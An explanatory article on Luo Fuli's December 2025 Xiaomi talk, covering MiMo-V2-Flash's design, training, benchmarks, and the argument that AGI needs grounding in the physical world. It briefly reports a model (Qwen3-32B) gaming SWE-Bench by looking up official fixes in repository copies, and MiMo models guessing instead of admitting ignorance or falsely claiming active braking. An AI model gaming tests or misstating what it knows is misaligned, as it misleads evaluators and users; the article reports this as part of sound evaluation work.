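# Luo Fuli's December 2025 Xiaomi talk on AGI and open models

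## Who gave the talk, where, and how do we know what was said?

On Wednesday 17 December 2025, Luo Fuli spoke in Beijing at a conference that the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi held for its business partners. Luo leads the team behind MiMo, Xiaomi's family of AI models, and had not appeared in public in that role before. She launched a new model, MiMo-V2-Flash, and argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work a human can, requires a move from language to the physical world. She also argued that AGI will reach everyone only if developers release their models openly.

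### Some terms

MiMo-V2-Flash is a large language model, a system that engineers train on large amounts of text to predict the next token, usually a word or a fragment of a word. The model is mostly a list of 309 billion adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer uses to calculate how probable each possible next token is. During training, an algorithm compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next and calculates a penalty, normally the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The penalty is about 1.39 for a probability of 0.25 and about 0.69 for 0.5. The algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Whatever the model has learned about grammar or the boiling point of water comes from this process, not from rules or facts entered by hand, which is why it matters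 to Luo's argument that the training material is text.

Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model attempts a task, such as solving a maths problem or writing code, and a scoring procedure checks whether the answer is right or the code passes its tests. The algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This works best where scoring is easy and unambiguous, as in competition maths and programming. Kitchen tasks are often harder to score.

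An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out tasks over many steps, rather than only answering questions. A coding agent, for instance, opens and edits files, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again. In *From Thinking to Doing*, the abstract of a Xiaomi talk at a machine-learning conference in July 2026, Zhang asked for coherence "across thousands of decision steps" at a practical cost.

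Embodied AI perceives and acts through a body, such as a robot or a car. In November 2025, a month before the talk, Xiaomi's MiMo team released MiMo-Embodied, a single embodied AI model for both indoor robot tasks and driving. Wallstreetcn's *Luo Fuli's first Xiaomi achievement! Open-source embodied large model* (2025) reported strong results on 29 benchmark tests.

Luo and Xiaomi call their releases "open source". For ordinary software, this means that anyone may read, change and share the code. A language model's behaviour depends mostly on its parameters, or weights, so a company that publishes them lets others run and alter the model, but may withhold the training data and much else needed to rebuild it. The narrower term for such a release is "open weights". Strict definitions of open-source AI also require information about the training data. The definition is unsettled in China too,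 where *Open-Source AI* (2025), a research report on the website of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, noted large disagreements over it. *Xiaomi Unveils Fast, Low-Cost AI Model* (zhangxinyue, 2025), an article on the Chinese business site TMTPost, reports that Xiaomi published all of MiMo-V2-Flash's weights along with detailed technical documentation, which makes the release "open weights" by any definition.

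### Luo's route to Xiaomi

Luo took a master's degree in computational linguistics at Peking University and in 2019 had eight papers at ACL, the field's leading conference, two of them as first author, according to Wallstreetcn's *Post-95 "AI genius" Luo Fuli's debut* (2025). Luo then led the development of VECO, a model trained on many languages, at DAMO Academy, Alibaba's research arm, and worked on the open-source release of AliceMind, another of the academy's language projects.

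In 2022 Luo joined High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns the AI company DeepSeek, and later became a researcher at DeepSeek. The best-known result of those years is DeepSeek-V2, a language model that, like MiMo-V2-Flash, uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token. Reports differ on how large Luo's part in it was. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, counted Luo among the core developers, while Ngo (2025), in *Chinese AI prodigy Luo Fuli leaves DeepSeek for Xiaomi*, mentioned only a contribution. Luo had spent most of a career working on language before telling the Beijing audience that language is not enough.

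Luo announced the move to Xiaomi on X on 12 November 2025, as Pandaily's *Ex-DeepSeek Core Developer Luo Fuli Joins Xiaomi to Lead MiMo Team* (2025) recorded. The post already stated the thesis of the December talk: "Intelligence will inevitably evolve from language to the physical world". Luo had some contact with Xiaomi before the announcement, since, as Ngo noted, a Xiaomi paper from October listed Luo as an "independent researcher". But the first MiMo model dates from April 2025, and Luo gave the talk only five weeks after the announcement. Luo was presenting the work of a team that had existed for some time, and it is hard to tell from outside how much of the new model Luo designed.

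Luo's standing in the company has since grown. In July 2026 Xiaomi reorganised its AI work so that the MiMo team supplies the base models and other groups adapt them for phones, cars and cloud services, according to *31岁罗福莉入职小米仅10个月 晋升22级触达职级天花板* (2026) on the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网). Two months later Xiaomi promoted Luo to level 22, which a person familiar with the company described as its highest rank. TechNode's *Xiaomi promotes MiMo team lead Luo Fuli to its top job level* (2026) reported the promotion, citing the Chinese outlet LatePost.

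### A room full of business partners

Xiaomi sells phones, home appliances, other connected household devices and, more recently, cars. The conference's name, usually translated as "Human-Car-Home", refers to the company's plan to make these products work together. According to company figures that zhangxinyue reported from the event, 742 million people use Xiaomi's software each month and its platform connects more than 1.04 billion devices.

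Most of those devices depend on other firms, which are the audience for a partner conference. They include the developers who write apps for Xiaomi phones (1.2 million worldwide, by Xiaomi's count), the more than 15,000 hardware makers whose products connect to its platform, and carmakers such as BYD and GAC Toyota that have agreed to use its in-car interfaces. In another keynote that day, Chen Junyu of Xiaomi's car division presented a year-by-year timetable for opening those interfaces to outsiders, ending with the car's central gateway in 2027, according to a report on the investor site Webull.

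Lu Weibing, Xiaomi's president, said the same day that the company would invest 200 billion yuan, about $28 billion, in research and development over the next five years, according to a TechNode report citing Xiaomi's social-media account. Lu expected spending of 32 to 33 billion yuan in 2025 and around 40 billion in 2026. The five-year total averages 40 billion a year, so if the five years start in 2026, the plan implies an increase from 2025 and then, on average, no further growth. Only part of the total is for AI. Caixin Global (2026) put the planned investment in AI at 60 billion yuan when Xiaomi launched its next models in March 2026.

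People in such an audience are deciding whether to build for Xiaomi's devices. They want to know what the model can do, what it costs to run and whether the company will stay committed, so a speaker gives them a launch and a long-range vision. The vision also suited Xiaomi's business. When the company later presented its 2025 results, Lu described its billion-odd connected devices as a data advantage in bringing AI into the physical world, Longport reported. Luo's thesis has AI moving into the area where Xiaomi is strongest. This gave Xiaomi a reason to like the thesis whether or not it is true, but it isn't evidence against it.

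No press account mentions Luo discussing misuse, safety testing or the dangers of AGI. Luo did talk about models' shortcomings, saying that most users still hesitate to give a model a truly complex task and that models that solve olympiad problems don't understand gravity. Both remarks led into what Xiaomi plans to build next. Reporters at the launch may have left out a sentence or two about risk, and Luo may have views on it that didn't come up in front of app developers and appliance makers, so the omission probably reflects the occasion more than Luo's views.

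### The talk in outline

Luo seems to have begun with biological evolution, arguing that language models have developed in reverse order, acquiring language first and not yet grasping the physical world. Luo then discussed MiMo-V2-Flash and the three questions behind its design: what language agents should work in (Luo's answer was code and calls to software tools), how to speed up the exchange between agents, and how to get more out of the later stages of training. The next generation of agents, Luo said, should complete tasks rather than answer questions, and should take in images and sound as well as text. They would need what Luo called a "physical model", an internal grasp of how the real world behaves over time. Luo closed with open source, estimating that China's open models were at least three years behind the best closed ones in 2020 and claiming that the gap had since shrunk to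 a few months.

### How good is the record?

A full recording probably exists. DIGITIMES's *Xiaomi unveils MiMo-V2-Flash open-source model to enhance human-car-home ecosystem* credits its picture of Luo to a "Screenshot from Xiaomi", and a page on the investor site Roadshowing has playback controls for the whole conference. But no complete video or Chinese transcript has turned up, so what we know of the talk comes from press reports and translations, and we can't check the quotations against the original. Luo spoke Chinese, so most of the English wording is a translator's.

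The account Wallstreetcn carried the same day is the fullest, because reporters from the Chinese newspaper Daily Economic News were in the room. It has the longest quotations on agents and openness. DIGITIMES and zhangxinyue are better sources for the physical-world argument, and they overlap enough to support each other on its main points.

Roadshowing's *2025小米“人车家全生态”合作伙伴大会* covers more of the talk than any of these but is by far the least reliable. It is a badly garbled machine-made summary, apparently of an automatic transcript. MiMo appears as a "base station large-scale MIMO model" (MIMO is a kind of radio antenna system), MiMo-V2-Flash becomes "MVA Flash", and Xiaomi's operating system appears under at least five names, so the summary's wording can't be relied on for quotations. Still, it is the main evidence that the evolution analogy came first in the talk and that Luo discussed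 the physical world just before open source. Where it agrees with a human reporter, as it does with DIGITIMES on the need for physical consistency and continuity over time, it adds a little confidence.

The human reporters disagree on several points, most of them easy to settle. zhangxinyue put the event on a Tuesday, but 17 December 2025 was a Wednesday. The Standard gives the day as Wednesday, and TMTPost's own short item of that date, *Luo Fuli Debuts Xiaomi MiMo-V2-Flash MoE Model at 2025 Ecosystem Partner Conference* (2025), says "this morning". zhangxinyue's longer article also credits Luo with the 200-billion-yuan plan, but TechNode and The Standard credit Lu, who as president is more likely to commit the company's money.

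The reports of how Luo ranked the new model are harder to reconcile. Wallstreetcn reports that Luo believed its coding ability "has entered the global top 2", with no restriction. Both TMTPost items limit the comparison to open-source models, which excludes the closed American models that most people would want included. The Standard's sentence allows either reading. Until someone checks a recording, it is fairer to attribute only the narrower claim to Luo. The reports also differ on cost. DIGITIMES says the model runs at half the cost of its DeepSeek rival, while zhangxinyue reports that Luo called it only slightly cheaper.

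The most important gap for the argument is what Luo meant by AGI. People use the term for anything from doing an average employee's desk work to matching the best human performance in every field, and only some include physical skill. No reporter recorded Luo choosing among these definitions. DIGITIMES comes closest, reporting Luo's argument that success depends on inferring how the world works in a physically consistent way. That describes a route to AGI but not a threshold for reaching it, since a system could predict falling objects perfectly and still be unable to do an accountant's job. The Chinese version of the November announcement is no more specific. It describes striving toward 我们心目中的AGI, which Tech Buzz China's *LUO Fuli (罗福莉)* (2026) translates as "the AGI in our hearts" and Wallstreetcn as "our vision of AGI".

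In a podcast interview around the release of a later MiMo model in spring 2026, Luo predicted AGI within two years and put progress so far at about 20 percent, according to The Standard's *Xiaomi open sources MiMo V25 Pro model under MIT license topping benchmarks*. A percentage implies that Luo has some end point in mind, but the reports of the December talk do not say what it is. The talk's claim that the way to AGI leads through the physical world is therefore easier to judge for some meanings of AGI than for others, and it is close to true by definition if AGI includes physical skill.

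## What did the launched model do, and how does it work?

Luo called MiMo-V2-Flash "step two on our AGI roadmap", according to Open Source For You's *Xiaomi Open Sources 309B-Parameter MiMo-V2-Flash*, and said the team had taken it from concept to production in a few months. The magazine names no other step. Step one was presumably the first MiMo model, from April 2025, but without knowing the later steps, we can't tell how much further Luo thought the team had to go.

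The model's design is much better documented. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (Xiao, Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which lists Luo as corresponding author, describes it in detail.

### A mixture of experts

MiMo-V2-Flash processes text in 48 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which lets a token draw on earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which then processes each token separately. In every layer but the first, Xiaomi split the feed-forward part into 256 smaller networks, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to the eight with the highest scores. The model therefore uses only 15 billion of its 309 billion parameters, just under 5 percent, for any one token. Nobody assigns the experts subjects such as law or chemistry, and the division of labour among them develops as they and the router are trained.

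This saves calculation but not storage. A computer running the model must hold all 309 billion parameters, about 309 gigabytes at one byte each, because the model may use any of them for the next token. "I wouldn't even call it a very large model," Luo told the audience, according to Wallstreetcn. That is a fair description compared with its Chinese rivals, DeepSeek-V3.2 with 671 billion parameters and Moonshot's Kimi K2 with just over a trillion. But a smaller model can store fewer facts. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, MiMo-V2-Flash scored 20.6 percent before post-training, against 27.0 for DeepSeek's model and 35.3 for Kimi K2.

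### Code as a language for agents

The first of Luo's three questions was what language an agent should work in, and the answer was code and calls to software tools. Unlike a sentence of Chinese or English, a command can be run by a computer, which then returns a result or an error. Xiaomi applied this idea in its set-up for long tasks, where documents, databases and tools all appear to the model as files that it opens with ordinary shell commands.

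For training, Xiaomi gathered about 90,000 coding tasks from real requests, such as bug reports on the software-sharing site GitHub, and built another 30,000 from material that included programmers' questions on Stack Overflow. The model got a working copy of the software and three tools, for running commands, replacing text in a file and declaring the job finished. It received a reward if its changes passed the tests. The team prescribed no procedure, so the model had to find one by trial and error. Xiao and colleagues found that this training also improved the model's results on other agent tasks and on maths, which gives some support to Luo's choice of code.

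SWE-Bench Verified measures the same skill on 500 real issues from Python projects. The table gives the percentages Xiao and colleagues report for this and four other agent tests.

| Test | MiMo-V2-Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Kimi K2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 73.4 | 73.1 | 71.3 | 77.2 | 74.9 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual (other programming languages) | 71.7 | 70.2 | 61.1 | 68.0 | 55.3 |
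| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 38.5 | 46.4 | 35.7 | 42.8 | 35.2 |
| BrowseComp (hard web searches) | 45.4 | 51.4 | – | 24.1 | 54.9 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service with tools) | 80.3 | 80.3 | 74.3 | 84.7 | 80.2 |

Xiaomi's release note, *MiMo-V2-Flash*, ranks the model in the top two among open models on "multiple" agent tests and first in coding. The coding results support the first-place claim, though the lead over DeepSeek on SWE-Bench Verified is only one or two issues out of 500. DeepSeek was clearly ahead on command-line work and web search. The comparison included only three open models, so placing second doesn't mean much.

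SWE-Bench also had a flaw that could inflate scores. Its copies of the software still contained later versions of each project, including the official fix, which a model can learn to look up during training. Xiao and colleagues found another model, Qwen3-32B, doing this in an experiment. They switched to corrected copies and checked repeatedly that MiMo-V2-Flash did not cheat this way.

The launched model had a more serious weakness, which came out two months later. When MiMo-V2-Flash wrote out its reasoning before answering, only 44 percent of its tool calls succeeded, a large defect in a model built for agents. Two updates raised the figure to 64 and then 97 percent. The launched model had scored its 73.4 percent in the mode that answers at once, according to Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Release Note 2026/02/04* (2026).

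### Faster communication between agents

Luo's second question was how to widen the "bandwidth" between agents, which Luo considered very low. The technical report describes no special channel for agents to communicate. Agents built on this model exchange text, so Xiaomi could speed up their communication by making the model read and write text faster.

For every token in the text, each attention layer stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value. To process a new token, the layer compares that token's query, a third list, with the stored keys, turns the matches into weights and takes a weighted average of the values. The memory for the stored lists and the computation for each new token both grow with the text, which is very long for an agent that has opened forty files.

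Xiaomi restricted most layers to a sliding window of the latest 128 tokens. Every five windowed layers are paired with one global layer, which has access to all earlier tokens. For a text of 256,000 tokens, about the longest the model accepts, six global layers would store 6 × 256,000 = 1,536,000 entries. One global layer and five windowed ones store 256,000 + 5 × 128 = 256,640, about a sixth as many. Across the whole model, storage falls by a factor of about 5.3 because Xiaomi also made the first layer global, which gives 9 global layers and 39 windowed ones.

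Earlier research had found that windows this short do damage. Xiao and colleagues tried the idea on a separate model with 32 billion parameters, and its score on the general-knowledge exam MMLU duly fell, from 57.3 with global layers throughout to 54.9. The remedy was a small change to the formula for the weights. They normally add up to one, so a layer that finds nothing useful in its window must still spread its full attention over those 128 tokens. Xiaomi added a learned number, the "attention sink", to the denominator:

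$$s_{ij} = \frac{e^{a_{ij}}}{e^{\text{sink}} + \sum_{j'} e^{a_{ij'}}}$$

Here $a_{ij}$ measures how well the query of token $i$ matches the key of token $j$, and $s_{ij}$ is the resulting weight. If all the matches are weak compared with the sink, every weight shrinks towards zero and the layer contributes almost nothing. With the sink, the MMLU score rose to 58.3, slightly above the all-global version's score.

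Surprisingly, the trial model did worse with a longer window. On MRCR, which tests whether a model can pick out the right passage from a long text full of similar ones, it scored 34.4 with a window of 128 tokens, 19.6 with 512 and 32.5 with global layers only. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a very short window forces the model to leave all distant connections to the global layers, while a medium one makes that division of work less clear. They call this a hypothesis and their study of the architecture preliminary. The finished model's record on long texts is mixed. It beat both open rivals on the LongBench V2 test but scored only 45.7 on MRCR, against 55.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 89.7 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

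The memory saving also took extra engineering. *Full-Pipeline Inference Optimization for MiMo-V2.5 Series* explains that the software Xiaomi's engineers first used to serve the model still stored every entry for the windowed layers, so they designed a separate store for those layers.

Writing is slow for a different reason. The computer has to fetch billions of parameters from memory to produce each token, and fetching them takes longer than the arithmetic it does with them. Checking several tokens at once therefore takes little more time than producing one. Xiaomi exploits this with multi-token prediction, in which three small add-on modules, each with 0.33 billion parameters, guess the coming tokens. The modules work in a chain, each guessing one token further ahead, as LMSYS's *SGLang Day-0 Support for MiMo-V2-Flash Model* (2025) explains.

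Suppose the text so far is "The cat" and the modules propose "sat on a". The main model checks all three words in one pass. Its own predictions match "sat" and "on", but it predicts "the" instead of "a". It therefore keeps the first two words and adds "the", producing three tokens in roughly the time it takes to produce one. Each step can produce at most four tokens. The average was about 3.6 for web page code, which is fairly predictable, and lower for exam questions.

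Xiaomi's documents differ on how much faster this makes the model. The release note claims 2.5 to 3.7 times, while the launch post, *Introducing MiMo-V2-Flash*, gives 2.0 to 2.6. Xiao and colleagues measured 1.8 to 2.7 times with 16,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, depending on how many requests the computer handled at once and how many guesses the main model accepted. Only Xiao and colleagues published full test conditions, and their highest figure is well below 3.7, so "about twice as fast" is the safer summary.

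### More from post-training

Luo's third question was how to get more out of post-training, the training that comes after a model has learned to predict text, including reinforcement learning. Training a model harder on one skill often makes it worse at another. Xiaomi's answer is a three-stage method called multi-teacher on-policy distillation.

1. Xiaomi fine-tunes the model on millions of sample answers, which makes it a usable general assistant.
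2. The team trains separate specialist versions, the teachers, mostly by reinforcement learning. Their fields include coding, web search, tool use, maths and safety.
3. The general model, now the student, writes its own answers to new prompts. The teacher for the relevant field writes nothing. It only calculates, for each token the student chose, how probable it would have considered that token.

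Each token then gets a score:

$$\hat{A}_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t)} + \alpha \hat{A}_{\text{outcome}}$$

The fraction compares the probabilities that teacher and student gave to token $y_t$, given the prompt and everything before it. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.4 and the teacher 0.8, the first term is log 2, or about 0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gave it only 0.1, the term is about −1.39 and training makes it less likely. The second term, with an adjustable weight α, rewards the answer as a whole, for example when a program passes its tests. The student's parameters θ then change so as to minimise

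$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} w_t\, \hat{A}_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t)\right]$$

which averages over prompts and over the $|y|$ tokens of each answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning often gives a single score to an answer thousands of tokens long and leaves the algorithm to find out which of them mattered. Here every token gets its own. And because the student is marked on its own writing, it learns to avoid the mistakes it actually makes, which it would not learn by copying a teacher's finished answers.

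The factor $w_t$ corrects for a mismatch between the program Xiaomi uses to generate answers and the one it uses to train on them. Tiny rounding differences can make the two programs compute different probabilities for the same token. The factor adjusts for small differences and discards the token if the difference is large. With a mixture of experts, the two programs may even send the same token to different experts, so Xiaomi records the experts used in generation and reuses them in training. That method comes from an October 2025 paper by Ma and six co-authors, including Luo, whose move to Xiaomi was not yet public.

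The student equalled or beat the best teacher on 8 of 12 tests, a good result but short of the technical report's claim, in its abstract, that the student can "perfectly master" its teachers' expertise. Its score on the maths competition AIME 2025 rose from 89.3 to 94.1 percent, just above the maths teacher's 93.9, and its score on SWE-Bench Verified rose from 67.8 to 73.4, just below the coding teacher's 74.2. On web search it gained 3 points but remained 6 behind the teacher, and in creative writing it got worse. Xiaomi also says the method needs less than a fiftieth of the computing power of the usual route to match the teachers. That figure can hardly include the computing power used to train the teachers, which Xiaomi produced by the usual route.

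A finished student model can go back to the second stage and become a better teacher for the next student. Xiaomi describes this loop as "continuous self-improvement", but the technical report leaves running it at scale to future work.

### Price, speed and outside tests

Xiaomi charged $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens, and quoted a speed of 150 tokens per second. In its release note, Xiaomi put the cost at 2.5 percent of Claude's, which matches the list prices. With three input tokens to each output token, the ratio Xiaomi used in its charts, MiMo-V2-Flash cost $0.15 per million tokens and Claude Sonnet 4.5, at $3 and $15, cost $6. The 2.5 percent figure therefore compares what customers paid, which includes each company's profit or loss.

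Luo said the model was about three times as fast as DeepSeek-V3.2, zhangxinyue reported. One press report said it cost slightly less than DeepSeek-V3.2, and the other said half as much. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured the cost of running its whole set of tests on each model. According to a post on the cryptocurrency site OKX that reproduces its findings, this came to $53 for MiMo-V2-Flash, $54 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and $1,294 for GPT-5.2. MiMo-V2-Flash used an unusually large number of tokens, including about 150 million on reasoning, which at $0.30 per million accounts for some $45 of the $53. "Slightly lower" is therefore the closer description of the cost of a whole job. The two reports may differ because a model can be much cheaper per token and still cost about the same per job.

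The firm's other results broadly match Xiaomi's. Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2-Flash* lists 96.3 percent on AIME 2025, 84.6 on the science test GPQA Diamond (Xiaomi had 84.3) and 95.0 on the telecom part of τ²-Bench, where the model led all those tested at the time. The outside tests also showed that the model tended to guess. According to Xiaomi's February note, when the launched model couldn't answer a question, it said so only 9 percent of the time, and the update raised this to 52 percent.

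All these scores date from the winter of 2025–26, and newer models have since beaten them. *Qwen3.6 35B A3B vs MiMo-V2-Flash*, a later Artificial Analysis comparison on a harder set of tests, shows MiMo-V2-Flash tied with an open Alibaba model that has about a ninth as many parameters.

### Could it simulate the world?

According to Wallstreetcn, Luo also said that the model had begun to show an ability to simulate the world. No press account describes a demonstration. The closest example is in Xiaomi's launch post, where a user asks for a simulated Mac desktop that runs in a web browser. The user wants a wallpaper that can be changed, a file browser that can switch between folders and create files, and a terminal that runs commands such as "mkdir", which creates a folder.

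This test is hard because a folder created in the terminal of a convincing desktop should also appear in the file browser, so the model has to plan for state that several programs share and change. Part of its training targeted this kind of skill. Xiaomi built artificial software environments in which the model had to work out hidden states from the results of its tool calls. In its web-design training, a second model used videos of the finished pages to score how they looked and behaved.

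But programmers invented the rules of a desktop and wrote about them at length, and the 27 trillion tokens of MiMo-V2-Flash's basic training included a great deal of code. Once the model has written the program, the browser runs the simulation. The model could probably also write a program in which a ball falls at 9.8 metres per second squared, since the formula is in physics textbooks. That would be evidence that it had learned physics from text, but not that it could look at a glass near the edge of a table and predict what happens when someone bumps into it, which is closer to what Luo meant by a "physical model". MiMo-V2-Flash can't attempt that from a picture, because it takes in only text.

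## Why did Luo say the route to AGI leads from language to the physical world?

Luo told the conference that more computing power and data had produced "an explosion in language capabilities" and given models a better grasp of how people think, according to zhangxinyue. But Luo criticized the order in which the models had learned things.

### The argument

Luo called AI development a kind of reverse evolution, DIGITIMES reports. Animals could see and move long before any could talk, but AI developers began with language and left the senses and physical reasoning for later. In Luo's view, this limits how well models understand complex surroundings and explains their odd mix of abilities. They can solve olympiad problems and imitate Shakespeare, but "fail to grasp basic concepts like gravity".

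Luo called the resulting mistakes "embodied hallucinations". In an ordinary hallucination, a model makes up a fact. The press accounts give no example of an embodied one, but a model telling a robot to rest a heavy pan on a paper cup would presumably count.

Luo's remedy was an agent with memory, senses and a "physical model". Engineers, who more often speak of a world model, usually describe it as a function:

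$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the current state of the world, $a_t$ is an action, and $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ is the predicted state a moment later. If the state is a glass near the edge of a table and the action is a push, a good $f$ predicts the fall. A robot could then simulate several pushes and choose a harmless one. DIGITIMES reports that Luo asked for inference that is physically consistent and coherent over time. Physical consistency means that the predicted glass doesn't pass through the table, and coherence over time means that a glass that has broken is still broken ten steps later.

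In Peking University's *How Luo Fuli Keeps an Earthy Touch* (2026), published a month after the talk, Luo also recalled seeing a small child on a walk across the campus and reflecting that a one-year-old who can't yet speak understands its parents' emotions from eye contact alone, which the most advanced AI cannot do. The story is good support for the idea that much of intelligence comes before speech, but weaker support for the physical model, because reading a parent's face is a social skill and has little to do with gravity.

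### Does evolution's order bind engineers?

The comparison with a one-year-old goes back at least to 1988, when the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make a computer play chess like an adult but difficult or impossible to give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old (quoted in Yuan, 2025, *ChatGPT 等语言大模型到底做对了什么*, roughly "What did ChatGPT and other language models get right?"). Moravec's explanation was that natural selection had refined seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and probably simpler than it feels.

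That argument is stronger than Luo's because it predicts which skills engineers will find hard, but it doesn't establish which they should build first. Evolution could not have started with text because no one existed to write it, and every creature along the way had to find food and avoid being eaten. Developers can start with text written by people who already had bodies, and an unfinished model doesn't have to survive in the wild. Developers may still have chosen a bad order, but the history of animals can't show that they did.

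Brain research gives Luo better support. Yuan discusses a 2024 review by Fedorenko and colleagues, which found that people who have lost their language to brain damage can still reason in many ways, and that the brain's language areas are mostly inactive during many kinds of thinking. Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer and longtime critic of the language-model route to AGI, endorsed the review. If thinking doesn't depend on language in people, a system that has mastered language might still lack much of what makes people intelligent.

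Yuan accepts the findings but rejects the conclusion. Even if people don't think in language, they write down much of what they have thought and seen, and a model can learn it from their writing.

### How much physics is in text?

Yuan is a linguist at the University of Macau and at Peking University, where Luo studied. Yuan took the first 500 sentences containing the word for "table" in a Chinese text collection and picked out 33 to find out what a model could learn about an everyday object. These mention wooden, stone and iron tables, legs and drawers, and round, square and long tops. People eat at the tables, hide under them and push them against doors. In one sentence, somebody hits their head on a table and gets a large bump. In another, somebody knocks a table, and the porcelain vase on it falls and smashes.

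The last is nearly the same as the case of the glass. A model that has to predict the words after "the vase on the table" will do better if it has learned that vases fall and break. Yuan expects thousands of such sentences to cover nearly everything people know about tables.

The exercise shows that the information is there, though a linguist who already knew what tables are picked out the sentences. Writers also leave out most of what a robot would need. Suppose someone pushes a vase of mass $m$ and base width $b$ at height $h$. If it doesn't slide, it tips when the force exceeds

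$$F = \frac{mgb}{2h}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For a one-kilogram vase with a ten-centimetre base, pushed twenty centimetres up, that is about 2.5 newtons, the weight of a quarter-kilogram bag of coffee. A language model can get the formula from a textbook and do the sum. It can't get $m$, $b$ and $h$ for the vase in front of it, because nobody has written them down.

Saining Xie, who has founded a company with LeCun to build world models, makes a related objection. He argued in a seven-hour podcast that language models are "word models" because they work with separate tokens, and that turning a continuous signal such as video into tokens loses information about the physical world. This account comes from a summary of the podcast that Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Omni generated in a Xiaomi demonstration of the model.

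Yuan concedes that text gives only an approximate and sometimes distorted picture of the world, like the shadows from which the prisoners in Plato's cave learn about real objects. Yuan also calls training on video together with text especially important. Both Yuan and Luo agree that perception would help, but Yuan, unlike Luo, thinks a model could reach AGI without it.

The experimental evidence Yuan cites is mixed and now old. Wang and colleagues (2024) used text-based virtual environments to test whether GPT-4 could predict how an action, such as boiling water, changes the state of the environment. This prediction task is the function $f$ expressed in words. GPT-4 was right about 60 percent of the time. LeCun saw this as confirmation that language models are not world models, while others replied that 60 percent accuracy without special training showed a partial world model.

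A partial model is of little use for planning. If errors are independent, a system that gets each step right 60 percent of the time has only about an 8 percent chance (0.6⁵) of getting five steps in a row right. Even at 99 percent per step, the chance of getting a hundred steps right is only 37 percent. This makes coherence over time hard to achieve, whether a model is trained on video or text.

GPT-4 did well on an easier problem. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, told it that a house had blue, white and yellow rooms, that yellow paint fades to white within a year, and that he wanted all the rooms to be white in two years. The model answered that only the blue rooms needed painting. GPT-4 is several generations behind today's models, so neither result is much evidence of what they can do.

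### Does the gravity claim hold?

Taken literally, Luo's remark about gravity was already wrong when Luo made it, since a model that does as well as MiMo-V2-Flash on the science questions of GPQA Diamond has the textbook concept of gravity. Luo more plausibly meant the understanding of a small child who has never heard of Newton but expects a dropped spoon to hit the floor.

Psychologists test this in babies by showing them something impossible, such as a box hanging in mid-air, and measuring whether they look longer. Researchers could test a model in a comparable way by showing it two videos, one of them physically impossible, and asking which is which. A model that understood nothing would be right half the time by guessing.

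Xiaomi has published a less rigorous but still informative demonstration of its MiMo-V2-Omni model. According to Caixin Global's *Xiaomi unveils trio of large AI models* (2026), it launched the model, which takes in images, video and sound as well as text, on 19 March 2026. Xiaomi says it trained the model from the start to anticipate what will happen next as well as describe what is there. In the demonstration, Xiaomi gave the model about six and a half minutes of dashcam footage from a coastal town, told it to act as the visual brain of a self-driving car, and published its answer unedited.

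Much of the answer is impressive. The model identified a green car entering a roundabout two seconds into the video and a pedestrian in a pink shirt crossing mid-block three minutes in. When the car passed a row of parked buses, the model flagged the risk that people hidden from the camera might step out from behind them, so it was doing more than labelling objects.

It also made a physical mistake. Near the five-minute mark it saw a woman with a pushchair at a corner and wrote that the pushchair "increases the stopping distance required". A car's stopping distance on a level road is roughly

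$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where $v$ is the speed, $t_r$ the driver's reaction time and $\mu$ the grip of the tyres. At 50 kilometres per hour, with a one-second reaction and dry tarmac ($\mu$ about 0.7), this comes to 28 metres, whoever is standing at the corner. The model may only have meant that a driver should leave more room, which would be sensible advice. Elsewhere it reported that "System braking is active", although it was watching a recording and had no brakes. That looks very much like an embodied hallucination.

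Xiaomi didn't publish a human driver's list of hazards for comparison, so we can't tell how many the model missed. Most of the hazards it found are in any driving manual. A model that recognised a parked bus and had read the manual could have written the warning about hidden pedestrians without any idea of how people and cars move. The demonstration shows that the model can connect what it has read with what it sees, which text-only models can't do. Predicting where the green car will be in two seconds would be better evidence that it has a model of the physical world, but the demonstration doesn't show that it can do this.

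### What Xiaomi built

Wallstreetcn names Luo, who leads the MiMo team, as a core author of the paper on MiMo-Embodied, Xiaomi's model for robot tasks and driving. It names Chen Long, chief scientist of Xiaomi's driving team, as project leader. The paper came out less than ten days after Luo announced the move to Xiaomi, so most of the work must have been done before the announcement.

The design follows the order that Luo criticised, since Xiaomi added vision to an existing language model. One network turns images into lists of numbers, and a second, smaller one converts them into a form that the language model can use. The language model then does the reasoning and writes the answer.

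Training had four stages. The team began with indoor tasks, such as judging where to grip an object, and then moved to driving scenes. Next it used examples with the reasoning written out, and it finished with reinforcement learning. Part of the scoring in that last stage was geometric. When the model had to draw a box around an object, the training program divided the area shared by its box and the correct one by the total area the two covered. If both boxes are ten units square and one is shifted sideways by five, they share 50 square units out of 150, for a score of one third. This score reflects how far off the model's box was, which a simple right-or-wrong mark would not.

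Of the 29 benchmark tests, 12 covered driving and 17 covered robot tasks. Wallstreetcn's article says the model came top in all 29, though it later calls the robot results "competitive", a weaker claim. In a comparison on finding objects around the home, MiMo-Embodied did better than GPT-4o and two other models. This is fair evidence that general training had left out something useful for robots, but it doesn't show that AGI needs it, since a model with extra training in almost any field will beat a general model in that field.

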